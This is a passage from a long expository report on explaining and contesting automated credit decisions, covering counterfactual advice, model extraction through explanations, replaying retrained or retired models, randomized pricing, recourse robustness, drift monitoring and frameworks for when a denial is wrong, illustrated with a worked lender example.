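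Improvement-focused advice is hard to produce because the lender has to know what causes repayment. Paying down credit cards may make people more reliable, or reliable people may be more likely to pay them down, and records of past loans cannot easily show which is true. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models, noting that they are difficult to build and explain, and that a person checking her file for mistakes can treat each entry separately. This reasoning works for mistakes, since correcting one entry need not change another, but it is less convincing for advice because a real change in someone's life often affects several features at once. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) likewise describes counterfactuals without a causal model as more useful for auditing and debugging than for recommendations.

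Avasarala and colleagues tested their causal method on real and partly synthetic credit data and found that it reduced the incentive to manipulate features that do not affect repayment. But they used a formula to determine how borrowers responded, so we can't infer from the result how many real people would open a dummy account.

### Four assumptions behind the advice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that make this kind of advice look simpler than it is. These assumptions apply to denial notices as well as to counterfactuals.

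Counterfactual explanations assume, among other things, that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. Suppose a lender tells a man to earn more. He takes a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment, and the lender turns him down again. If he had waited for a raise in his old job, a smaller increase might have been enough, because his length of employment would have grown too. A causal model could account for this link. More simply, as Ustun and colleagues suggest, the lender could list the features he must keep unchanged.

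Anyone giving advice also assumes that the training data can put different features on a common scale. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, just as the age of a lender's customers changed which approved file was nearest to the applicant's. Ustun and colleagues measure effort in percentiles instead, but percentiles still describe the population rather than the applicant. Asking her what she would find difficult is better, though Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can list every constraint in advance.

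A third assumption is that the features matter only for this decision. Someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance should not stay in her current one just because a lender values long employment. To account for this, the lender would have to learn about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her choices. Offering several options largely avoids the problem, because she can reject one without telling the lender why.

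Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, that moving a feature in the recommended direction always helps, and that the outcome is yes or no. A model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five, so an applicant could overshoot. Constraints like those in the Wells Fargo model would prevent that. Loan decisions also involve an interest rate, and a lender could explain how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most, so the applicant should be able to name the rate she wants.

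These replies considerably weaken the objections, but most of them require the lender to reveal more or to let people explore the model. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and they suggest considering a fiduciary duty, which would legally oblige lenders to act in the applicant's best interests. They also call for research on what people do with the explanations they receive. That research seems the most urgent, since the experiments described so far in this section used datasets rather than borrowers.

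### What detailed advice gives away

The applicant's three explanations together reveal every decision that version 1 can make. That version denies people who have a short history, high utilization and at least one of the other two faults, and approves everyone else. A competitor who saw all three explanations, and assumed that removing a fault never turns an approval into a denial, could copy the lender's decisions without learning the 4, the 3 or the 2.5.

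Counterfactuals can reveal even more about linear models. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, proved that a single exact counterfactual can reveal the whole decision rule if the lender measures closeness by ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest line from a file to the boundary between denial and approval meets that boundary at a right angle, so its direction gives the relative weights. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 5, both in thousands, and the nearest approved file has 33 and 9. The changes are 3 and 4, so the lender must approve applicants when 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 3 × 33 + 4 × 9 = 135.

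If distance is measured by adding up the absolute differences in each feature, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, a copier may need one more counterfactual than the model has features, or five for a model with four. A distance that makes explanations easier to read can therefore also make the model harder to copy. These results assume exact answers and a copier who can submit any file. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) also demonstrated efficient copying of models built from decision trees, using optimal counterfactuals.

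*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, a copy trained on counterfactuals from 1,000 queries agreed with the original model about 93% of the time on an income dataset. Such figures can overstate the danger from explanations, because a copier can also learn from the decisions alone, and many of the studies changed other parts of the attack when they added explanations. The review concludes that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

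Explanations can reveal personal data as well as information about the model. Otto and colleagues cite work on methods that present a real person's data as the counterfactual. Oksuz and colleagues review attacks that use the distance to a counterfactual to infer whether someone was in the training data. In another attack, the attacker practises on explanations of invented files, then reconstructs a customer's private inputs from that customer's leaked Shapley report. Companies should therefore protect explanations as carefully as the customer files they describe.

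In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. A few years of German repayment data would be better evidence about gaming than any simulation. The federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv 2026) describes complaints from people whose ratings fell from "very good" to "good" or lower although their finances had not changed. One found the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints do not show how common this is, but some people evidently doubt that a score is fair even when they can calculate it themselves.

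### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision could ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and the system.

Kyle Behm's case illustrates why people need to choose which counterfactual questions to ask. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs, which led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests. An employer could truthfully have told him that more work experience would have got him hired, but that would not have helped with his complaint. He needed to know whether a better result on the personality test would have changed the decision. He also had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition did not affect his work, which the employer's software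 could not have known. Letting him choose the questions would have used that knowledge and made it harder for the company to select a convenient explanation.

It can be hard to know which changes to ask about. Suppose the applicant can make three queries and has only the notice that names her delinquency and inquiries. She would probably ask about removing the delinquency, then the inquiries, then both. The answers would be no, no and yes, and she would have no queries left to ask about utilization. An experienced case worker might have asked about utilization first. Huang and Grote compare this role to that of a doctor, who asks about things that a patient with a headache would not think to mention.

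Some complaints would also take many queries. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same file. Checking every combination takes three queries for two such characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Case workers cost money, and companies may object that the answers reveal trade secrets. Huang and Grote also worry that well-off people would find it easier to use what they learn to game the system, which could widen inequalities. They offer the proposal as one pragmatic option and leave open how much cost is acceptable.

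They want to limit queries mainly to protect privacy and to stop people from reconstructing the model. A limit for each person protects the model less than it seems to, because applicants can pool their answers. Version 1 can receive only 16 different files, so six people with three queries each could map all its decisions. A larger model would be much harder to map this way, especially if the lender answered only yes or no, because that reveals far less than showing the nearest approved file. A lender could try the idea on a few hundred denied applicants, half of them with a case worker, and count how many found something worth challenging.

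## When the model changes after the decision

The answer to a "what if" question holds only for the model version that produced it. Suppose the lender retrains its model on recent loans and replaces version 1 with version 2 on 1 June 2026, three months after it denied the applicant. In version 2, a short history adds 1.5 points by itself, where it used to add nothing, and still adds 4 together with high utilization. The rest of the formula and the cutoff of −2 stay the same:

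version 1: score = −8 + 4*su* + 3*d* + 2.5*i*

version 2: score = −8 + 1.5*s* + 2.5*su* + 3*d* + 2.5*i*

The applicant's recorded file scores 1.5 under both versions, so an analyst who tested version 2 by rescoring the March applications would see no change in her score, even though her Shapley shares change. With a clean file as the reference profile, her short history adds 1.5 points when it comes before utilization in the ordering and 4 when it comes after, for an average of 2.75. Utilization adds nothing when it comes before history and 2.5 when it comes after, for an average of 1.25.

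| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the recorded file | 1.5, denied | 1.5, denied |
| Share of delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Share of recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of short history | 2 | 2.75 |
| Share of high utilization | 2 | 1.25 |
| Reasons on a two-reason notice | Delinquency, inquiries | Delinquency, short history |
| Score with utilization corrected | −2.5, approved | −1, denied |

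The two versions make the same decision on 15 of the 16 possible files. They differ only on the applicant's true file, which has a short history, a delinquency, recent inquiries and low utilization.

If the lender regenerated her reasons in July with version 2, they would contradict the notice she got in March, although each list is accurate for its own version. The lender should therefore store both the score and the reasons it sent. Such changes in reasons may be common. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and 25 models of the same type. Of 6,602 denied applicants, 43.2% got a different top reason depending on the model. The simulated data had five closely related measures of income, such as salary and bonus, so one model could easily rely on a measure that another ignored. A lender that grouped these measures into one factor, as in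 the Wells Fargo procedure, would avoid much of this variation. Grouping would not help with version 2, where the relationship between two different factors has changed.

### Which version should settle a dispute?

If the applicant finds the bureau's mistake in July and asks the lender to review the denial, she wins under version 1 of the model but loses under version 2.

She is disputing something the lender did in March, which favours using version 1. On that day the lender was approving everyone with her true file, so without the mistake she would have received a loan, as others like her did. If the current version governed, the lender could defeat a complaint by delaying, and someone who needed months to find an error could lose because the lender had retrained the model in the meantime. The old records may also be unusable with a newer model. The CFPB's interpretation of Regulation B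 allows a creditor that uses an automated system to make decisions to keep only the information it entered into that system. If version 3 used income, the lender might have no income figure from March to enter.

The argument for using version 2 is that the lender now knows more. Version 1 estimated the default risk of people with her true file at 8%, but version 2 estimates it at 27%, more than twice the 12% that the lender accepts. If version 2 is right, approving her in March would have been a mistake in her favour, though a loan with about a one-in-four chance of default may not do her much good. Applicants whom version 1 treated unfairly would also want the lender to use version 2 if it fixed the problem.

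Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, offer a way to separate these arguments. They distinguish three decisions: the actual one, the one that a person's true features warrant at the level of risk the lender accepts, and the one that would match what she goes on to do. On their account, a wrong input is grounds for reversal if correcting it changes the decision and the model is right about the corrected file. They add that a lender can hardly dispute the second condition without doubting the model it relies on. But this lender has already doubted version 1 by replacing it, so the framework can support either side.

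Version 1 seems the better test of whether the denial was wrong, because it was the rule the lender chose to apply to everyone that day. Version 2 is relevant to the remedy. The lender could honour the approval on the March terms, and would bear that cost only for the few people who can prove an error. If it refuses because of version 2, it should treat the refusal as a new decision, with its own record and notice. Anyone whom an old version treated unfairly could still reapply under the new one.

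### Replaying a model that keeps changing

The lender can apply version 1 in July only if it has kept it. If the model is retrained on a schedule, the lender must save each version, its preprocessing code and the dates it was in force. Storage is cheap. A 50 MB model saved every day for Regulation B's 25-month retention period takes up about 38 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

Models that update continuously are harder to preserve. If the model changes after each of 10,000 daily decisions, saving every copy takes 500 GB a day, or about 380 TB over 25 months, nearly all of it duplicate data. Instead, the lender can save one copy each night and log the updates in order. To recover the model that scored someone at 14:07, an engineer loads the previous night's copy and applies that day's updates up to the last one before 14:07. Each decision record therefore needs to include the number of the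 last update made before the decision.

The order in which a model learns from outcomes affects where it ends up. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new outcome. After a 1 and then a 0 it ends at 0.25, but after a 0 and then a 1 it ends at 0.5. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a language model trained so that others could audit the process, requires a replay to process the same data in the same order and to reproduce the result of every arithmetic operation exactly.

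The second requirement can fail even on one machine. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) describes training an investment model repeatedly on the same device, with the same settings and seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The starting weights were identical, yet results on the validation data ranged from −5.1% to +33.5% because the software could vary the order of its arithmetic. Fixing that order makes training repeatable but slower. A range this wide is probably an extreme case, since the model's actions determined what data it learned from next, so small differences could grow.

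*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites work in which Chen and colleagues reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, and guidance that training can be repeatable on a given platform and software release. Exact repetition is generally not guaranteed on different chips or later releases, so a lender that may have to rebuild a 2026 model in 2028 should keep the old software and access to the same kind of hardware. It can also store a fingerprint of the model with each decision, to check that a rebuilt copy matches the model that made it. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints for 10,000 decisions a day take up only 320 KB.

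Credit outcomes arrive slowly, so a simpler solution for lenders is to keep the model fixed during the day and update it overnight. Fraud teams have a better reason to update minute by minute, but they should expect higher logging costs.

### When someone asks for their data to be erased

A lender can replay a decision from a saved version of the model without the training data, but it needs that data to rebuild a model from logged updates. Suppose a former borrower whose loan helped train version 1 asks the lender to erase his data, and the lender must comply. The lender can delete his record and still replay the applicant's denial, because the saved formula is unchanged. But nobody can then repeat the training exactly to check that version 1 came from the data the lender says it used.

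The deletion does more damage when the model updates continuously. If his repayment was the 4,000th update on a Tuesday, the lender can no longer rebuild any of the models that existed between that update and the copy saved that night. It can still rebuild Wednesday's models because they start from that copy. Saving copies more often would reduce the number of models lost. Logging the change to each weight instead of his data would let the lender rebuild them all, but the log could take as much space as saving a full copy after every update if each update changes every weight. Someone might also be able to infer his data from the logged changes.

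A trained model can retain some information about the people in its training data. The strictest way to remove one person's information would be to retrain the model without that person's data and destroy the old version, but that would also destroy the evidence other people need to dispute the old version's decisions. A reasonable compromise is to stop using the old version for new decisions and keep one sealed copy until the deadline for disputes has passed.

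### Models that a vendor retires

A bank that uses a vendor's language model may lose access to it long before anyone disputes a decision. Suppose a bank used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draft a memo about a loan applicant on 2 March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired that model on 30 November 2026, and requests to retired models fail. The bank has to keep the application until April 2028 but could rerun the request that produced the memo for only nine months.

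Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) shut down with the model they are based on, so a bank can lose a model it helped to train. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for continued access. A bank that needs to replay past decisions should put continued access in the contract before it uses the model.

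Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, so a request that includes it now returns an error. Logs of settings may also be wrong. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, although the requests didn't set one. A bank should log each request exactly as its software sent it.

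The stored text can still support a limited replay after the model is gone. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, can rerun the surrounding software with the recorded responses in place of the model. This would let the bank test whether its own code handled the memo correctly, but not whether the model would write the same memo again. Khatchadourian points out that stored responses are not enough if the rerun sends a query that the original run did not.

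*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports only how often a replay on a hosted model matches the original action, because the output of hosted models varies even while they are still available. It found that a local model replays exactly when it uses a fixed seed and handles one request at a time. A bank that runs a downloadable model itself can therefore keep the model available and replay its decisions exactly under those conditions, if it also keeps the hardware and software.

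### When part of the outcome is random

Some systems experiment on their customers to learn. Suppose the lender wants to know how interest rates affect demand, so it randomly offers each borrower with a score of −4 a rate of 17% or 19%, with equal probability. Two people with identical files can then get different rates, and no feature explains the difference.

A feature attribution can account only for the average price that a file would receive:

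price − reference price = sum of feature shares + (price − average price for this file)

Suppose the reference profile pays 12% and a borrower draws 19%. Her features account for 6 of the 7 percentage points of difference, because the average price for her file is 18%, and the random draw accounts for the other 1. An explanation tool that divided all 7 points among her features would wrongly attribute the effect of the draw to them. A counterfactual explanation also could not guarantee her 17% at her score of −4, because any file with that score faces the same draw.

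When a lender tests two prices by giving each applicant one at random, the decision record has to include the random draw, the probability of each price and the name of the experiment. Anyone replaying the decision must reuse the recorded draw, because a new one would give the other price half the time. A dishonest lender could claim that a price was random when an employee had chosen it. To rule this out, the lender can commit to a secret seed before the test and calculate each draw from the seed and the application number. An examiner who is later given the seed can repeat the calculation.

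An examiner can also look at many draws together. Among 10,000 borrowers, about 5,000 should get the higher price, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 100. If 5,400 of 10,000 borrowers from one neighbourhood got it, the lender would need to explain the excess. A borrower whose 19% rate came from a fair draw has no error to correct, but she can still object to having her interest rate set at random.

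### Advice that stops working

Suppose a man had the same recorded file in March as the applicant, but his utilization really was high. The lender told him that low utilization would get him approved, and he spent three months paying down his cards. When he reapplied in June, version 2 gave him a score of −1 and the lender denied him again.

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) was an early attempt to measure how often this happens. The researchers trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained the same kind of model on a later or corrected dataset and counted how much of the advice failed. The failure rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the data, the model and the method. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports similar tests. *Robust to Which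 Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compares eight methods of generating advice on eight kinds of model change, including retraining on resampled data, a new random starting point and a different network design. The table shows results for the nearest-file method of Wachter and colleagues.

| Data | Model | Advice that failed after the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions, 1978 then 1980 | Logistic regression | 98% | Rawal and colleagues |
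| German credit data, before and after corrections | Logistic regression | 4% | Rawal and colleagues |
| German credit data, before and after corrections | Random forest (many decision trees) | 37% | Rawal and colleagues |
| German credit data, before and after corrections | Logistic regression | 46% | Upadhyay and colleagues |
| Small-business loans, earlier then later | Logistic regression | 69% | Upadhyay and colleagues |
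| Home-equity credit, eight kinds of change | Small neural network | 48% | Kostrzewa and Zięba |

The results in the second and fourth rows come from the same kind of model, the same method and two versions of the same credit data, yet one failure rate is more than ten times the other. Failure rates evidently depend heavily on details of the training and the search, so a lender cannot quote its customers a rate from the literature.

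Such advice is fragile because the search for the nearest approved file stops just past the boundary between denial and approval. Rawal and colleagues worked out the consequences for a simple case, in which the distance past the boundary follows an exponential distribution with rate *ρ*. If retraining shifts a straight boundary by *δ* against applicants, the share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−*ρδ*)

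If the decision boundary shifts by the average distance that the advice takes people past it, 63% of the advice stops working. The retrained model can still give nearly everyone else the same decision as the old one. In tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba, retraining on resampled data changed only about 5% of ordinary predictions.

Robust recourse looks for advice that would survive a range of future models. Upadhyay and colleagues search for

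min over *x′*, max over *θ′* near *θ*: loss(*x′*, *θ′*) + *λ* · cost(*x*, *x′*)

Here *θ* is the model's current weights and *θ′* is a possible future set. The loss is high when a model would reject the proposed file *x′*, and *λ* sets how much the effort counts. In *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), the software finds the nearby weights that are worst for the proposed file, changes the file to lower the loss under those weights, and repeats both steps until the file stops changing.

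Under version 1, the man's file would score −2.5 if he lowered his utilization. If retraining raised the −8, the 3 and the 2.5 by just 0.2 each, it would score −1.9 and fail. Removing the delinquency and the inquiries instead would give −4, and the file would still pass if both of the remaining numbers rose by 1. The more robust advice would therefore be to remove those two items, which might take him years rather than weeks. Allowing for changes of 0.2 would still not have covered version 2, in which the weight for a short history alone rose from 0 to 1.5.

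Advice designed to remain valid when a model changes sometimes takes more effort to follow. On the German credit data with logistic regression, the robust method of Upadhyay and colleagues raised the share of advice that still worked after the model changed from 54% to 94%, but tripled the average effort score from 1.02 to 3.13. On the small-business loans, it raised the share from 31% to 98% with slightly less effort. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), which proposes a competing method, found that Upadhyay and colleagues' method could demand changes up to 30 times as large as the competing method's and altered at least half of a person's features.

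Kostrzewa and Zięba found a similar spread on the home-equity data. The RobX method tests whether slightly altered copies of the proposed file would also be approved. If they would not, it moves the file towards a safely approved past applicant. Its advice remained valid after essentially every model change, but required changes to the file at least 2.2 times as large as ordinary advice did. With another method, APΔS, 95% of the advice remained valid, and the required changes were slightly smaller than with ordinary advice. Yet on a breast-cancer dataset, only 11% of APΔS's advice remained valid when the model was retrained from a new random starting point. A lender therefore has to test a method on the kind of retraining the lender uses.

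Advice can also stop working because the model is retrained on people who followed it. König and colleagues imagine a company that tells rejected software engineers to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Many of them use tools that fake daily activity, so the retrained model stops rewarding it. In an experiment with college admissions data, retraining on people who had followed the advice cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for two standard methods of generating advice. Advice that targeted only the causes of good grades kept working. König and colleagues had set the assumed effort of each change so that the standard methods would recommend the wrong kind. The experiment therefore shows how badly such advice can fail, but not how often. They also constructed an example in which even advice to get a real degree failed once a fifth of the training data came from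 people who had followed it.

Other people's gaming could have produced version 2. If many people with short histories opened a second card to lower their utilization, their scores would have improved but their repayment would not. Retraining would then associate a short history with risk even when utilization is low, and add the 1.5. The applicant, whose utilization was low all along, would be scored as riskier as a result.

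Rawal and colleagues consider it critical that lenders can honour the advice they give. The lender could promise to use version 1 for anyone who completes the steps within a year. This seems better than asking borrowers to make larger changes to guard against retraining, because the lender decides when to retrain and should bear the consequences. The promise should cover only steps that are likely to reduce the risk of default, which would exclude a second card.

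### Monitoring for drift

Lenders retrain because the world changes, and they look for signs of this through drift monitoring. *CredWise* (2026), a system for assessing credit risk, uses a common measure called the population stability index to compare applicants from 2007–2016 with those from 2017 and 2018:

PSI = Σ (*aₖ* − *eₖ*) ln(*aₖ* / *eₖ*)

Here *eₖ* is the share of earlier applicants in group *k* and *aₖ* the share of recent ones. If the share with high utilization rises from 30% to 40%, the index is 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.3) − 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 is a minor change and one above 0.25 is a major change.

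The index needs no repayment data, so a lender can calculate it immediately. But it can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to default. If short histories became riskier while the mix of applicants stayed the same, the index would be zero. The lender could find the 1.5 points that version 2 adds only by waiting to see which borrowers defaulted and comparing the results with its forecasts.

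CredWise also checks whether the most important features keep their ranking over time. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare feature importances between models retrained each year. The similarity equals 1 when two sets of importances have the same proportions. These measures describe whole populations and can miss changes that matter to one person. The applicant's own shares under versions 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but one of the two reasons on her notice has changed, and correcting her file no longer gets her the loan.

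Smaller lenders may feel little pressure to do any of this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the April guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### The outcomes a lender never sees

The lender sees outcomes only for the people it approves, so a new model version can also change what the lender can learn. Version 1 approved people with the applicant's true file, so the lender could learn that more of them defaulted than it had forecast. Version 2 denies them all. If a brief wave of layoffs caused those defaults, the lender will have no new loans to people with this file to show that the risk has fallen again. It will still see outcomes for people with a short history and only one other fault, but it has to assume that what it learns from them also applies to people with both other faults.

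Lenders call their attempts to fill this gap "reject inference". Some assign rejected applicants the outcome that the current model predicts, so the next model mostly reproduces the current one's predictions. Others check with a credit bureau whether the applicant repaid a similar loan elsewhere. This is real evidence, but the other loan may have been smaller or cheaper, and there is no repayment record for rejected applicants who didn't borrow from anyone else.

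The most direct solution is another experiment, in which the lender approves a small random share of the people it would normally deny. Suppose 5,000 applicants have all four faults in their files, but for 1,000 of them the high utilization is a bureau error. If version 2 is right about what their true files imply, 82% of the 4,000 with accurate files would default and 27% of the other 1,000, or about 71% overall. If the lender approved 100 of the 5,000 at random, it would expect 82 defaults and see about 71, a gap that is unlikely to be luck. But the experiment is expensive, and it would leave dozens of people with loans they could not repay. Testing people just above the cutoff would cost less, and would show whether 27% is right for people whose files correctly show what the applicant's file should show.

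Even the larger experiment would not help her. The lender would learn that its forecast for the recorded file was too high, and retraining would lower the score from 1.5 to about 0.9. That would still be far above the cutoff, because the model would have learned the average risk of everyone with the same file, and most of them really have high utilization.

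## What evidence would overturn a decision

Retraining the model will not get the applicant her loan, so she has to contest the March denial, and an explanation alone won't be enough to do that. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that someone who learns her risk score was 0.73 may understand the decision and still have no way to verify the score, try other inputs or produce evidence against it.

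### Contesting, improving and justifying

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds to demand that a company revoke a decision. They use "revoke" loosely, to include reviewing, correcting or rerunning the decision. They distinguish contestability from recourse and from justification, which is the argument for using the model at all.

| | Contestation | Recourse | Justification |
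|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reverse a past decision | Get a better decision in future | Show that the model is fit for use |
| Concerns | One person | One person | Everyone the model scores |
| Who has to act | The applicant, by finding an error | The applicant, by changing her circumstances | The lender and its experts, by testing the model |
| Attitude to the decision | It may be wrong | It was right | Single decisions are not at issue |

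A lender can have a good justification for using a model and still have to reverse one of its decisions. A model that is right about 95% of people may be worth using, but that figure doesn't show whether a particular applicant is in the other 5%. Similarly, a model can treat two racial groups equally on average and still reject one person because of race.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence an applicant needs to start a review (the triggering standard) from the evidence she needs to get the decision reversed (the overturn standard). Their definition uses the triggering standard. A card statement from January might persuade this lender to recheck the applicant's utilization, but she would probably need the statement for the month that the bureau reported to get the denial reversed.

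Their account also assumes that software makes the decision alone. If an employee uses a score to decide, the applicant has to find out how the employee used it, because a person can misuse an accurate score or correct for an inaccurate one.

### Errors that a counterfactual can expose

Counterfactual explanations are good at exposing some kinds of discrimination, but they reveal data errors only by chance. Huang and Grote imagine a company that rejects Kenji for a job. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but the company would also have hired him if he had been white. They argue that Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race even though it is not the smallest change, because any measure of "smallest" is disputable. This seems right, since the dependence on race is no more acceptable when an extra year of experience would also have got him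 hired. But if a model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, a counterfactual that changes only the entry for race would miss the problem.

A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model rates Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that it would not do so if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, and the counterfactual is useful to him only because he knows this. He may be able to show that the model's reason does not apply to him, but its forecast could still be right, because thalassemia can itself cause anemia and tiredness.

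Aisha's case is closer to the applicant's. A bank refuses her a mortgage because its system wrongly records her debt-to-income ratio as too high, perhaps because of a clerical error, outdated data or a wrong formula. If a counterfactual gives the ratio she needed, she can calculate her own and see that it was already low enough. A counterfactual about another feature would not help her find the error. Errors like this are random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably reveal them. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show her its record and ask whether it is correct. They think this guarantees that someone will find any error. That is too optimistic, because people overlook mistakes, but showing her the record is much more direct than hoping for the right counterfactual.

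### What it means for a denial to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues make "wrong" precise by comparing three decisions. Write 1 for approval and 0 for denial. Let *y* be 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not, *x* her true features and *x̃* the features on file. The true probability that someone with features *x* repays is *p*(*x*), and the model's estimate of it is *p̂*(*x*). The lender approves people whose probability of repayment is above *τ*, which is about 0.88 for this lender because it accepts a default risk of up to about 12%. Then

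decision that matches the outcome: *d*\* = *y*

decision that her features warrant: *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, otherwise 0

actual decision: *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, otherwise 0

They call a decision normatively contestable if it differs from *d*\*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from *d*(*x*). They also define two weaker faults, which concern files within a small distance of hers:

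| What is wrong | In symbols | Does it justify reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision misjudges what she would do | *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *y* | Yes, but nobody can observe *y* in advance |
| The decision misjudges what her features warrant | *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*) | Yes |
| The model decides wrongly about some similar file *z* | *d̂*(*z*) ≠ *d*(*z*) | No |
| The model's estimate is off for some similar file *z* | *p̂*(*z*) ≠ *p*(*z*) | No |

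This framework holds the lender to its own principles. It accepts the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay and its chosen level of risk, so it does not cover the complaint that a 12% cutoff is too strict, though that complaint may be fair. Freiesleben and colleagues choose this approach because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender will find it hard to reject its own standards. They concede that many questions remain open when the lender's interests conflict with the applicant's.

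The first row of the table has little practical use on its own because every lender accepts some error. If version 1 is right that people with the same recorded file as the applicant have an 82% risk of default, then 18 of every 100 of them would have repaid. The lender misjudged those 18, but it had no way to tell them from the other 82. It is more useful to ask what a person's features warrant.

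Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision with a fault in the second row also has the faults in the two rows below it, but their proof assumes that the recorded features are true. Even if Version 1 were right about every possible file, the applicant's denial would still be wrong because the lender scored a file that was not really hers, and someone who examined only the model would find nothing to correct.

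### An error somewhere nearby

People often judge an explanation by comparing it with rules of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a German credit dataset. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382, which conflicts with a continuity rule that very similar people should get the same decision. LIME's linear formula gave the loan amount a positive weight, which conflicts with a monotonicity rule that asking for more money should not improve someone's chances.

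Both conflicts suggest a bad model, and this tree was deliberately bad. It classified 68% of the people in the dataset correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. But neither conflict shows that this applicant should have got the loan, as one of their counterexamples demonstrates.

Suppose that people differ in one feature, *x*, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals their true probability of repayment. The lender approves anyone above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

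| *x* | True probability | Model's estimate | Warranted decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Deny | Deny |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Deny | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The person at 0.20 learns that someone at 0.26 would have been approved, and complains that the two are almost the same. The complaint is sound, because both files warrant the same decision. But that decision is a denial, so the lender's mistake was to approve the person at 0.26, and the person at 0.20 has no claim to a loan.

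LIME gives even weaker evidence. Near *x* = 0.60, the model's estimate falls as *x* rises, although the true probability goes up. This shows that the estimates are wrong, but every decision for *x* between 0.5 and 0.7 is right.

"Somewhere nearby" slightly understates what the counterfactual shows. If two files warrant the same decision and the model treats them differently, exactly one of the decisions is wrong. That is a good reason for a review, even if it doesn't justify a reversal. More seriously, the continuity rule can't hold everywhere, because any cutoff separates some people who are nearly identical, such as applicants with scores of −1.99 and −2.01 at this lender. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old, whom a lender may rightly treat differently because only one of them can legally take out a loan.

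They make a similar argument about Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018. An anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the decision. The software makes altered copies *z* of the file *x* and measures how often the decision stays the same among copies that meet the conditions *B*:

precision(*B*) = P( *d̂*(*z*) = *d̂*(*x*) | *z* meets *B* )

For the applicant, "short history, high utilization and a delinquency" has a precision of 1 under version 1, because those three faults give a score of at least −1, so the lender denies her with or without the inquiries. "Short history and high utilization" has a precision of 0.75 if the four combinations of the other two faults are equally likely, since version 1 approves only the copies with neither. Every anchor with a precision of 1 includes high utilization, so this method would have shown her the entry that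 her notice left out.

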